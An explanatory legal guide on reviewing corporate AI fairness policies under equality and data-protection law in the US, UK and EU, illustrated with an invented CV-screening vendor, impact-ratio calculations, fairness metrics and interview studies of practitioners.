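# Legal review of AI fairness policies under anti-discrimination and data-protection law

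## What is a fairness policy, and which laws apply to it?

A fairness policy is a company's written set of rules for measuring, limiting and correcting differences in how its AI system treats groups of people. Banks, recruiters, insurers and software firms have reason to write one, because a system can be accurate on average and still work badly for one group. For example, a hiring model may shortlist far fewer women than men, or a speech recogniser may misunderstand some accents. The policy usually specifies which groups the company will compare, which statistic it will calculate, how large a gap it will accept and what its engineers must do when a system exceeds that limit.

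In-house or outside counsel check AI fairness policies against two bodies of law. Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, lenders and many others to disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race or sex, and it often also covers practices that look neutral but have the same effect. Data-protection law limits what organisations may do with information about individuals, with tighter limits on sensitive facts such as ethnicity and health. Both apply to a fairness policy because a company cannot compare groups without some idea of who belongs to each.

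Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, version 2 (2022), is a detailed published example of the rules product teams follow when they build AI systems. One of its fairness goals covers systems that affect who gets resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. A team building such a system first identifies the demographic groups at risk, including groups defined by several factors, such as older women. For each metric, the team sets a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive the opportunity, and it chooses that maximum itself because the public text contains no number. It then tests the system against the maximum and reconsiders the training data, input features, objective function and training algorithm, giving priority to gaps above the maximum. If a gap remains, the team documents any justifiable factors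 that account for it and publishes both the gap and the factors for customers.

In the fairness goals of Microsoft's 2022 Standard, the instruction "Consult with your attorney" appears only at the redesign step, next to the statement that "it is seldom clear how to make such trade-offs". The step where teams check their data for missing groups and collect more has no such instruction, though a recommendation attached to it mentions privacy requirements. A European lawyer would probably want to be consulted earlier. Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a "re-engineered" version with separate chapters for developing and for deploying AI.

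Industry guidance on hiring tools is similar. *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (Gray and Rice, 2026) advises companies to test for unintended bias even where no law requires it, and to avoid calling a product "bias free". Two staff members of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, wrote it with experts from Workday, LinkedIn, UKG and Dayforce, which all sell or run workplace software.

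### The sample policy

Consider an invented company that sells a CV-screening model to employers in the EU, the UK and California. The model reads each CV, gives it a score and shortlists the applicants whose scores clear a cutoff. The company's fairness policy, the "sample policy", has five clauses:

1. The company records applicants' sex and ethnicity, and estimates ethnicity where it is missing.
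2. At each release, the lower group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the higher group's.
3. If a release fails clause 2, engineers retrain the model with a fairness constraint or set separate cutoffs for each group.
4. Among models of similar accuracy, the company ships the one with the smallest disparity.
5. The legal department keeps the test results, and the company publishes a summary.

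Before a new release, the company runs the model on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The model shortlists 300 of the men and 210 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable outcome, so the rates here are 30% and 21%. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher:

21% ÷ 30% = 0.70

The release fails clause 2. It would have passed if the model had shortlisted 240 women, 30 more than it did, but employers often cannot interview extra people. If the shortlist has to stay at 510 names, the model passes only by moving at least 17 places from men to women, which gives 283 men, 227 women and a ratio just above 0.80. Most of the legal problems with clause 3 arise because those 17 men lose places they would otherwise have had.

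The 80% figure comes from the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces federal law on job discrimination. Computer scientists have widely adopted it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls such thresholds "often arbitrary" and notes that a single ratio is unreliable for small groups, where chance alone can produce a large gap. The weight that courts and regulators give the rule differs between countries.

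Clause 3 offers two kinds of bias mitigation, meaning any change to data, training, scores or cutoffs that a company makes to reduce a disparity. Retraining with a fairness constraint changes what the model optimises. Ordinary training minimises prediction error; the constrained version minimises something like

prediction error + λ × (gap between the groups' selection rates)

where a larger λ makes the training process give up more accuracy to close the gap. Separate cutoffs leave the model alone and change only the pass mark. In Ferrara's account, the first method typically gives the better balance between accuracy and fairness but depends on the type of model, while the second avoids the cost of retraining and can be fitted to a finished product, often at some cost in quality.

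Retraining and separate cutoffs also differ in when they use a person's sex, which matters to lawyers. Engineers who retrain a model need the sex of the people in the training data, but the finished model can score new applicants without it. Separate cutoffs require knowing every applicant's sex when the decision is made.

Clause 1 is harder to carry out than it looks, because applicants apply to the employers and the company may never see their data. Gray and Rice note that technical and contractual barriers often prevent developers from seeing their customers' records, so developers generally test on aggregated, public or synthetic data. An employer that tests on its own applicants sees real results, but only for its own jobs.

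Missing answers are the other difficulty. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarizes tests of a tool that grades applicants from A to D. An outside firm, Secretariat, completed the analysis in March 2026, using six months of applications for Workday's own jobs in the New York City area, limited to the five job profiles with the most applicants. It excluded everyone who had not given their sex or race, or who had given conflicting answers. The sample policy would instead estimate the missing ethnicities, perhaps from surnames and addresses. Excluding people is safer for privacy, but the results may be misleading if those who decline to answer fare differently from the rest.

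The same page is a reasonable example of the summary that clause 5 promises. It reports "no evidence of disparate impact" based on impact ratios, and Workday warns that results may differ with other employers' jobs, applicants and settings. Outsiders can learn something from it, but much less than from the underlying data.

### What the law calls discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, and the list varies by jurisdiction. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, national origin and sex in employment, and separate statutes add disability and, for people aged 40 and over, age (Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues, *Fairness in AI*, 2024). The UK lists nine "protected characteristics" in a single statute, the Equality Act 2010: race, sex, disability, age, sexual orientation, religion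 or belief, pregnancy and maternity, gender reassignment, and marriage and civil partnership. EU employment rules cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation.

The sample policy covers fewer characteristics than any of these lists. It measures only sex and ethnicity, so a model that rejected most applicants over 55 could pass clause 2 at every release.

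Discrimination takes two main forms. The first, called disparate treatment in the US, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. You can test for this by changing the attribute, holding every other fact constant and seeing whether the decision changes. Suppose the company sets the interview cutoff at 70 points for men and 66 for women. A man who scores 68 is rejected because of his sex, since a woman with the same score gets an interview.

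The European counterpart of disparate treatment is direct discrimination, but the two match only roughly. Giannopoulos and colleagues describe disparate treatment as intentional discrimination, whereas the UK test for direct discrimination is objective. Binns and Kirkham (2021) explain in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* that a good motive is no defence, and that a person can discriminate directly without being aware of it. An employer also normally cannot justify direct discrimination by pointing to a worthwhile aim, except in some cases about age. Good intentions are therefore little help under UK law to an engineer who lowers the women's cutoff.

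Disparate impact is the US term for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Claimants need not prove intent. The European counterpart is indirect discrimination. Under the Equality Act, it occurs when a "provision, criterion or practice" applies to everyone but puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as finding people who can do the job.

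The UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* in 2017 that claimants do not have to explain why a practice hurts their group. Binns and Kirkham consider this especially relevant to AI systems. A woman whom the model rejected, for example, could rely on the figures of 300 and 210 without knowing how the model scores a CV. Whether those figures are enough to win depends on legal tests that vary by country.

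### Three measures of fairness

Researchers have expressed equal treatment as formulas, and a policy has to specify which to use. In the notation below, Ŷ = 1 means the model shortlists the applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant could do the job well, S is the model's score and A is the group.

- Demographic parity (also "statistical parity") holds when the model shortlists the same share of each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men).
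- Equal opportunity holds when the model shortlists the same share of each group's capable applicants: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = men).
- Calibration holds when applicants with the same score are equally likely to be capable, whatever their group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = women) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = men) for every score s.

Clause 2 is a loose version of demographic parity that accepts a ratio of 0.80 instead of 1. The choice of measure matters because the same release can fail one and pass another. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 men and 280 of the 1,000 women could do the job, and that the model shortlists 60% of the capable people in each group, 240 men and 168 women. The other 60 men and 42 women on the shortlist could not do the job. The impact ratio is still 0.70, yet equal opportunity holds exactly. Shortlisted women and men are also equally likely to be capable,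 at 80% each, which is the idea behind calibration applied only to the shortlist. However, the model shortlists 10% of the men who could not do the job, compared with about 6% of such women.

If 400 of the women are capable instead, and the model still finds only 168 of them, it finds 42% of the capable women and 60% of the capable men. Equal opportunity then fails badly, even though the selection rates are the same as in the previous case.

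A company cannot observe capability, Y, directly. It usually relies on records of whom managers hired or how they rated staff. If those managers underrated women, the figure of 280 counts the people they approved of, and a model that passes the equal opportunity test has copied their judgement. This is the best argument for demographic parity, which needs no record of who was capable. The argument against it is that groups of applicants sometimes differ in relevant qualifications. Ferrara gives the example of a model whose results correlate with sex only because sex correlates with education level. Demographic parity would flag that model as unfair, and forcing a correction could make it less useful. Clause 2 is therefore defensible as a prompt to investigate, but much weaker as a definition of fairness.

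### Why deleting the sex column does not help

Removing sex from the data, a common first response that researchers call "fairness through unawareness", does not stop a model from discriminating, because other facts in a CV carry the same information. A variable that stands in for a protected attribute is called a proxy, and CVs contain many, such as first names, sports teams, part-time work and years out of employment.

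Career breaks alone can produce the whole disparity. Suppose 10% of the men and 40% of the women in the test have a long gap in their work history. The company has deleted the sex column, and the model shortlists 33% of applicants without a gap and 3% of those with one.

| | No career gap | Career gap | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 33% of 900 = 297 | 3% of 100 = 3 | 300 |
| 1,000 women | 33% of 600 = 198 | 3% of 400 = 12 | 210 |

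The model has applied one rule to everyone, without information on anyone's sex, and the result is still 300 to 210. Training data makes this worse, because a model trained on past hiring decisions learns any tendency earlier managers had to reject people with employment gaps. EU legislators recognised this risk in *Recital 57* of the AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, which says that recruitment systems "may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination" and includes women among the examples.

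The company could delete the career-gap variable too. A flexible model would then use part-time work or the dates of each job instead, and after enough deletions the company would lose information that employers legitimately want. If the company also removes sex from the test records, nobody can calculate the 0.70 any more. It can keep sex out of the model's inputs and still hold it in a separate file for testing.

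Equal selection rates do not prove that a model treats groups equally, either. Ferrara describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel in the totals. To detect this, he and his co-authors propose calculating how much each feature contributed to each decision, then training a second model to predict an applicant's group from those contributions. If its predictions are more accurate than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. A release that scored 1.00 under clause 2 could fail this test.

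### The laws that apply

The company sells in three places, so several statutes reach the same five clauses.

| Place | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| US | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Bars disparate treatment and disparate impact in employment by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin |
| US | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Bars discrimination in lending, so it would apply if the company sold credit-scoring models |
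| US states | State law, such as California's employment rules | Applies state discrimination law to automated hiring tools, in California since 1 October 2025 |
| EU | Equality directives | Oblige member states to prohibit direct and indirect discrimination, at work and in some other areas |
| EU | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Restricts the use of personal data, and prohibits the use of special category data unless an exception applies |
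| EU | AI Act | Sets testing, documentation and other duties for high-risk AI systems |
| UK | Equality Act 2010 | Bars direct and indirect discrimination at work, in services and in some other areas |
| UK | UK GDPR | Keeps the GDPR's main rules in UK law, with its own exceptions |

California matters to the company because it has customers there. The state's rules came from the California Civil Rights Council, whose *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) presents them as a clarification of how existing law applies to automated decisions. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025), says an automated tool can break state law through direct discrimination or disparate impact.

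In the UK, a software vendor can face civil liability for discrimination even if its customers do the hiring. Section 111 of the Equality Act covers anyone who instructs, causes or induces someone else to discriminate, and Binns and Kirkham single out people who present themselves as experts as particularly exposed. A company that tells employers its model is fair, based on a bad test, could therefore be at risk.

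The AI Act calls a company that develops or markets an AI system, such as the vendor, a "provider", and an organisation that uses one a "deployer". It puts the heavier duties on providers of high-risk systems. The list of high-risk uses, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces as *Annex III*, includes systems that "analyse and filter job applications", so it covers the sample product. The duties have not started yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the start date for systems on that list has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From then on, the provider must have procedures to detect, prevent and correct bias in its data.

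The GDPR and its UK counterpart affect clause 1 the most. They give the strictest protection to special category data. *Special Category Data*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the categories: health, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, sex life, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, political views, religion or philosophical belief, and membership of a trade union. Sex and age are not on the list. The UK rule, headed *Processing of special categories of personal data*, covers the same categories.

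Clause 1 therefore covers two kinds of data that European law treats very differently. Recording that an applicant is a woman involves ordinary personal data, for which the company needs a lawful basis and sensible safeguards. Recording that she is of Pakistani origin is unlawful unless an exception applies. Because this prohibition covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, it may also apply to an estimate based on her surname.

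### Where the laws collide

The company found its 0.70 only because it knew the sex of 2,000 applicants. To run the same check for ethnicity in the EU or the UK, it needs special category data, which the law by default prohibits companies from using. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes bias detection and correction as "a substantial public interest" and lets companies use special category data for that purpose under strict conditions. Many US state privacy laws require consent to use such data, but applicants may refuse, and those who agree may not be typical of all applicants.

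If the company stopped testing, the model would still shortlist 21% of women and 30% of men, and a rejected applicant could still sue the company or its customers without having to prove intent. If the company does test, it has to decide what to do about the gap. The quickest repair is the lower cutoff for women, which turns away the man with 68 points because he is a man. Retraining with a constraint is less blatant because the finished model doesn't take an applicant's sex as an input. But engineers still use sex to decide how to change the model, and lawyers disagree about whether that makes it unlawful.

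Binns and Kirkham found a similar tension in UK law on disability. Data-protection law may restrict the use of a person's disability status in an automated decision, while equality law may in practice require the organisation to take it into account. The company with the CV-screening model is in much the same position with sex and ethnicity. It needs separate legal justifications for holding the data and for acting on what the data shows.

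## What does counsel do in the review?

Counsel's main job is to work out whether the company has the legal justifications it needs, ideally before engineers build anything that depends on the answer. This usually takes several rounds of review. A lawyer who sees the policy only once, just before launch, can do little except approve it or delay the product.

No statute sets out the steps, and companies divide them differently. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, expects organisations to consider fairness from project design through data collection and evaluation to the system's retirement. The stages in this table follow roughly the same order.

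| Stage | What counsel receives | Question counsel answers | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | A description of the product, its customers and its countries | Which laws apply, and to whom? | Advice |
| Data collection | A list of data fields, sources and retention periods | May the company hold each field for this purpose? | Conditions, or refusal for some fields |
| Choice of metric | The proposed statistic, groups and limit | Does the test cover the groups and gaps that could lead to a claim? | Advice or a condition |
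| Mitigation | The engineers' proposed fix | Does the fix itself discriminate? | A condition or a refusal |
| Release | Test results and any remaining gap | Could the company defend this version? | A signed record |
| Monitoring | Live results, complaints and planned changes | Does anything here undermine the earlier advice? | New advice, or a return to an earlier stage |

### The stages, applied to the sample policy

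Some of the most useful legal advice comes before anyone has chosen a metric. If the product team says the model predicts whom a manager would hire, counsel should object, since such a model would copy those managers' preferences. A model that predicts who will do the job well is easier to defend, although the company then has to find data on job performance. Counsel also needs to know where the customers hire and whether anyone looks at the applicants the model rejects. In the memo on the sample policy, counsel would point out that the policy omits age and disability.

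Counsel next reviews the list of data fields. US lenders have long experience with this, and *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes how they review each input to a credit model. A former regulator told the researchers that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists. Red variables may not go into a model, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible link to credit. A recruiter might list a required driving licence as green, a career gap as yellow and a first name as red.

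Clause 1 covers data used for testing rather than scoring, so it needs separate advice. Counsel would probably approve recording applicants' sex if the file is kept out of the model's inputs. Recording their ethnicity would have to wait until the company had documented an exception that permits it.

Lawyers and engineers most need each other when choosing the metric. Thompson and Shumpert, a lawyer and a data scientist writing for general counsel in Legal Dive, list questions that lawyers and engineers must settle together, including which demographic categories to test, which fairness constraint to use and how well the model must perform for each group. An engineer can calculate a ratio for any group but may not know which groups the law protects. Counsel may have no official number to offer, and a lawyer in the lending study complained that regulators had given no "concrete, crispy, guidance"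 on metrics. For clause 2, a sensible condition is to investigate any ratio below 80%, without treating a higher ratio as enough to close an investigation.

Clause 3 will probably take the longest. Counsel will very likely refuse separate cutoffs, because these use an applicant's sex in every decision. Retraining with a constraint is harder to judge, and the advice will differ between countries. Counsel can also suggest a different method, such as the one used at a lender in Black and colleagues' study. Engineers there built many candidate models and used demographic data only to measure the results. One engineer said the legal and compliance staff were "happy with that level of arm's length".

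At release, counsel reviews the results for the version the company wants to ship. The ICO expects organisations to test for discriminatory outputs, document the tests and deal with problems before they decide to go live. US lenders write a justification memo for their regulator when a model they want to launch shows a disparity. By one account, the lender uses the memo to describe the model, its variables, its performance and the tests, and to explain why it did or did not adopt any less discriminatory version it found. The sample company could use the same format and add the name of the person who accepted the remaining disparity.

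In the EU, counsel will soon also have to check whether each release significantly changes a system's design. When the AI Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027, a system already on the market will be exempt until such a change. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the duties, confirms this exemption in its recitals. Retraining the model to close a gap between men and women might count as a significant change. If it does, the company could avoid the full duties by leaving the gap in place. Counsel should point out that discrimination law applies whether or not the system is exempt.

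After release, the main danger is that nobody tells counsel what has changed. Thompson and Shumpert note that software can work well for its developers and then produce biased results in a new population. An employer might buy the CV model for graduate recruitment and later use it to hire warehouse staff. It helps if the policy lists the events that trigger a new legal review, such as a new country, a new type of job or a complaint from an applicant.

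### The two impact assessments

European law adds two formal documents to this process. The first is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written analysis that the GDPR requires before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must carry it out. Employers are normally the controllers for their own recruitment, and the vendor is probably the controller for tests it runs for its own purposes, so each may need to complete a DPIA for the same product.

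The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, published a standard form for data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) in 2026. EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) lists reasons for doing a DPIA, including automated evaluation that leads to decisions with significant effects on people, and large-scale use of special category data. A CV-screening model fits the first description. Testing it with ethnicity records may fit the second, so the bias test may need its own impact assessment.

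The controller fills in the template in this order:

1. It describes the data, the purposes and the systems involved.
2. It gives a legal basis for each purpose and, for special category data, the exception it relies on.
3. It justifies each data item and its retention period.
4. It explains why the plan is effective and the least intrusive option, with evidence about the alternatives it considered.
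5. It rates the likelihood and severity of each risk, adds safeguards and rates the risks again.
6. It records the data protection officer's advice and, where appropriate, the views of the people whose data it uses.

Step 4 is the hardest for clause 1. The company would have to show why it needs an estimate of each applicant's ethnicity when it might instead test on volunteers or synthetic CVs. On step 5, the EDPB notes that a very severe harm may make a risk unacceptable even if the harm is unlikely.

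The form ends with the controller's decision to reject the plan, approve it, approve it with conditions, or consult the data-protection authority. Controllers consult the authority when they cannot reduce a high risk but still want to go ahead, or when national law requires it. Conditional approval is probably the most useful option for counsel, because the conditions go into the record that the company must be able to show a regulator. According to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), a public consultation on the template ran until 9 June, after which national authorities were to adopt it as their only form or align their own forms with it.

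The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment covers fewer organisations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* applies not to providers but to deployers that are public bodies, private organisations providing public services, or users of certain credit and insurance systems. A city council that buys the CV model would therefore have to do one, but the vendor and a chain of clothes shops would not. Private hospitals and schools may have to do one too, because the European Commission's *Recital 96* gives healthcare and education as examples of public services that private entities provide.

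The deployer must describe how, when and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must complete the assessment before first use, update it when the facts change, and send the results to the authority that supervises the AI market. It may rely on an assessment the provider has already done, so the provider's counsel should expect public-sector customers to ask for one. These duties also start on 2 December 2027.

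The rights assessment overlaps with the DPIA. Where the DPIA already met an obligation, the original text required the rights assessment to "complement" it. Under the 2026 amendments, the deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them in. ECNL, a campaign group for civil society organisations, welcomes this compromise in *AI Omnibus* (2026) because some in industry had wanted to abolish the rights assessment. It adds that organisations do not publish their DPIAs, and that in practice DPIAs do not cover fundamental rights comprehensively.

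A council using the CV model could copy the description of the data from its DPIA into the rights assessment. It would probably have to write the parts on human oversight and on harm to particular groups itself, unless its DPIA was unusually thorough. Counsel should mention that the completed assessment goes to the market authority, including any passages copied from the DPIA.

### Who advises and who decides

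In-house counsel's client is the organisation, so counsel owes loyalty to the company as a whole, not to the engineer who asked the question, the executive who wants to launch, or the job applicants. If lawyers have reviewed a hiring model, that does not mean any of them represented the applicants.

Counsel normally advises on a release rather than deciding it. An engineer told Black and colleagues that "fair lending is a legal advisor" and that an executive may ignore the advice and accept the legal risk. Several other participants described the same arrangement. A refusal in the table above is therefore strong advice. If the business ignores it, the lawyer can take the matter to more senior management but usually cannot stop the release alone.

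The decision belongs to the product owner, the manager responsible for the product and its results. This is reasonable, since the product owner can weigh legal risk against the business's other needs. The product owner also has to weigh fairness against performance. Fair lending staff described modellers who rejected any alternative that performed even slightly worse. One participant from an outside firm called the argument over how much performance to give up "the source of half of my misery in life". Two participants thought the modellers were being unfair, because they often let a model's performance decline by several percent before retraining it for other reasons.

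Under data-protection law, the data protection officer has protections that in-house counsel usually lacks. Not every company must appoint an officer, though a vendor that scores applicants on a large scale probably has to. The UK's version of the rule, headed *Article 38 Position of the data protection officer*, has the same core protections as the EU's. The company must involve the officer early in every data-protection issue and provide resources and access. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it.

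This independence means the officer cannot also make the decisions. The European Trade Union Confederation's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v. FC* summarises a 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may not give the officer tasks that involve determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data. Norway's data-protection authority used similar reasoning in a case that ended in a fine of 4 million kroner, according to Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all*. So the officer can criticise clause 1 but should not write it. A small company whose general counsel is also the officer needs to check whether counsel in practice decides how the company uses applicants' data.

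Regulators are also more likely to see the officer's advice than counsel's. The EDPB template has a space for the officer's opinion and another for how the company acted on it, whereas counsel's advice often stays confidential. If the two disagree about estimating ethnicity, a regulator who reads the DPIA will see only the officer's opinion unless the company explains its decision there.

Companies hire outside counsel when they need local knowledge, a second opinion or a defence in court. In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2021), participants from hiring firms reported bringing in discrimination-law experts for the regions where they operate. Outside lawyers can compare the company's practice with what they have seen elsewhere, but they depend on the facts it gives them. For example, their opinion that a model "does not use sex" is of little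 use if nobody told them about its career-gap variable, which can act as a proxy for sex.

### What interviews with practitioners found

Most of the evidence on how this works comes from interviews. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and two ran controlled experiments. About 80% of the studies included participants in the United States, and nine included any in Asia. Deng, Balayn and colleagues found that companies have made responsible-AI work more professional and routine, but that staff still lack training and organisational support. Since researchers mostly recorded what people told them, the findings may make participants' work look better than direct observation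 would.

Lawyers are scarce in this literature because compliance staff are hard to recruit. Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations about obtaining demographic data for bias tests, and four of them had legal or policy roles. Of the 38, 34 worked at for-profit technology companies and about 80% were in the US. Almost all interviewees described access to demographic data as a significant barrier, which matched an earlier survey by Holstein and colleagues. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had gender and age, but few outside employment, healthcare and some financial services had data on race. A product manager at a social media firm said that people asked "Where's race?" after every assessment.

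Several of their findings are relevant to the sample company. Business-to-business vendors generally had very little sensitive data. Hiring firms that corrected their models mostly used specially collected data sets, generally from clients. A leader at one hiring firm was "deeply opposed" to inferring applicants' demographics, which is what clause 1 proposes. Another participant found that customers in a foreign country did not consider demographics important, so a vendor may struggle to get test data even from employers who could lawfully provide it.

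Andrus and colleagues did their interviews before the AI Act existed, and most of their participants had no regulator inspecting their fairness work. Black and colleagues studied US lenders that regulators examine, conducting 35 interviews of up to an hour with engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators. They interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and their data predates the recent federal retreat from disparate impact.

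Every participant at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated unit, and nearly all believed that they had to test their models. The tests varied widely. Many firms separated the modellers from the testers to keep race out of the models, so the modellers could not see the demographic data or even the test results. One engineer said that after a bad result, the testers told the modellers to change the model, but the modellers did not know how.

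Some lenders were relaxing this rule. One had given modellers an automatic tool that provides a little information about disparities without revealing anyone's race or ethnicity, and limited how often they could run it. A lawyer there explained that a modeller could infer the demographic information from 150 runs. A similar tool might suit the sample company, whose engineers would otherwise have to retrain the model without knowing which changes helped.

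### Do lawyers stop companies from measuring?

Engineers often complain that legal departments block bias tests because a measured disparity becomes evidence against the company. The interviews partly support this. A product manager told Andrus and colleagues about "this sort of balancing test that the lawyers are applying", in which they weigh the benefits of testing against the risk that the results leak or turn up in litigation. Others said that not collecting the data was often easier. Many recalled their companies rejecting bias tests that needed new data, though often because of privacy concerns. A lawyer in the lending study also thought that testing without a legal mandate could increase a firm's legal risk.

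This fear has some basis, because a company that finds a ratio of 0.70 and ships the model anyway has documented that it knew about the disparity. The participants worried in particular about finding discrimination without a clear plan to deal with it. Clause 3 looks like such a plan, but if counsel rejects separate cutoffs and doubts the retraining, the company may be unable to make the repair it promised.

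Still, the lending study suggests that legal risk leads to testing at least as often as it prevents it. A lawyer at one lender said that without fair lending risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and that examinations by regulators worried the firm more than lawsuits did. A participant who knew the insurance industry saw no regular bias testing there and thought insurers would start only when required to. Lawyers respond to whichever risk is larger, so they may see the test result itself as the main danger unless regulators examine the firm, in which case having no test is riskier.

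For the sample company, not measuring is the riskier choice in at least two of its three markets. An employer's records contain the 300 men and 210 women, so a claimant's expert may be able to calculate 0.70 even if the vendor never did. The company would then first see the figure in a dispute, with no explanation ready. In the UK, the ICO warns that going live without effective checks for discrimination may breach data-protection law, whether or not it also breaches the Equality Act. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems will, from December 2027, have to look for bias, and they may already use special category data to prepare, under strict conditions. The argument for measuring is weaker for employers that buy the model, because the provision that lets deployers use such data doesn't require them to test.

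Counsel can reduce the conflict by settling before the first test who will see the results, how far they can stay confidential, which gap will trigger action, and which repairs counsel will accept. A test with an agreed response is much easier to defend than one whose worrying results were set aside.

### What legal approval leaves open

Counsel's approval means that the company can probably defend the policy. A policy can meet that standard and still be unfair.

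US credit law requires lenders to justify a practice that causes a disparity, not to remove every disparity. One lender in Black and colleagues' study compared its model's predictions with the past default rates of black and white borrowers, and rated the model low-risk if the predictions did not widen the gap between the two groups. This test may satisfy an examiner, but past default rates partly reflect who got expensive loans and insecure jobs, and a model that reproduces them continues the pattern.

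The sample policy has the same weakness. Suppose a new release shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, a ratio of exactly 0.80. Suppose also that 400 people in each group could do the job, and that the release shortlists 240 of the capable men (60%) and 192 of the capable women (48%). The release passes clause 2, and an employer might be able to justify the result in court if no better method were available, but the capable women it left out would have good reason to call it unfair.

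Discrimination law also protects only certain groups. An applicant whom the model marks down for attending an obscure university may have no claim unless the pattern tracks a protected attribute. An engineer in the lending study said that, even among protected attributes, firms tested mostly for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. A legal review usually doesn't settle whether an employer should score CVs by machine at all.

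Someone other than counsel has to raise these questions, and many engineers will not do it unprompted. Most of the industry professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) took fairness to mean simply bias that they could quantify. The EDPB template at least requires a company that did not consult the people whose data it uses to explain why. In the lending study, staff who wanted their firms to go further than the law required sometimes gave up on legal arguments and asked colleagues, "would you really want your grandmother to know that we were doing this?"

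## Does European data-protection law allow protected attributes to be recorded for bias testing?

Yes, but recording ethnicity is much harder to justify than recording sex. Until July 2026, the ban on processing special category data, such as ethnicity, had no exception in most EU countries that a private software vendor could comfortably use. Article 4a of the AI Act now provides one, but clause 1 as written would breach several of its conditions. UK law has an older and simpler exception.

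### Legal basis and exception

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, every use of personal data needs at least one of six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the organisation's legitimate interests. Article 9 also bans the use of special category data, such as ethnicity, unless an exception applies. Data used under an exception still needs a legal basis under Article 6, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 in a case about a German medical service that had assessed the health of one of its own employees. A company that holds ethnicity data therefore has to satisfy both articles.

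Recording sex needs only a legal basis, and legitimate interests is the natural one for a private vendor. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) concern companies that collect web data to train AI, but they restate the test that applies whenever a company relies on this basis. The company must pursue a legitimate interest and need the data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest.

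Clause 1 should pass the legitimate-interests test for data on sex. The company clearly has a legitimate interest in finding out whether its product discriminates, and it needs the data to do so. The balancing of interests depends on how the company handles the answers. An applicant could lose a job if recruiters see her sex beside her CV, but the risk is small if it is stored in a file they cannot open. The company must still tell applicants how it uses their answers, and they have a right to object.

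The legal basis can vary with the date and the customer. Once the AI Act's duty to examine data for bias starts in December 2027, the company can probably rely on a legal obligation instead of legitimate interests. A city council that tests the model on its own applicants cannot rely on legitimate interests for its official tasks, and would normally rely on its public task.

Recording ethnicity requires both one of these bases and an exception. If the company accepts counsel's advice to test for age and disability too, it can add age with little extra paperwork but needs an exception for disability, which is health data. It should also store sex and age separately from the sensitive answers. In a 2023 judgment about Meta, the Court of Justice held that the ban covers a whole set of data if a company collects it in one block and cannot separate the sensitive items.

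### Why consent from applicants is weak

Explicit consent is the most obvious exception in Article 9, but it is valid only if given freely, meaning that people can refuse or withdraw it without negative consequences. Job applicants have reason to doubt that they can. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the EDPB called it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees, because the balance of power makes a free choice unlikely.

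The guidelines accept that consent may be valid where refusal has no consequences. A voluntary form that recruiters never see comes about as close to that as a job application can, so the company has some argument for relying on consent. But the lawfulness of the whole file would then depend on how applicants understood the form.

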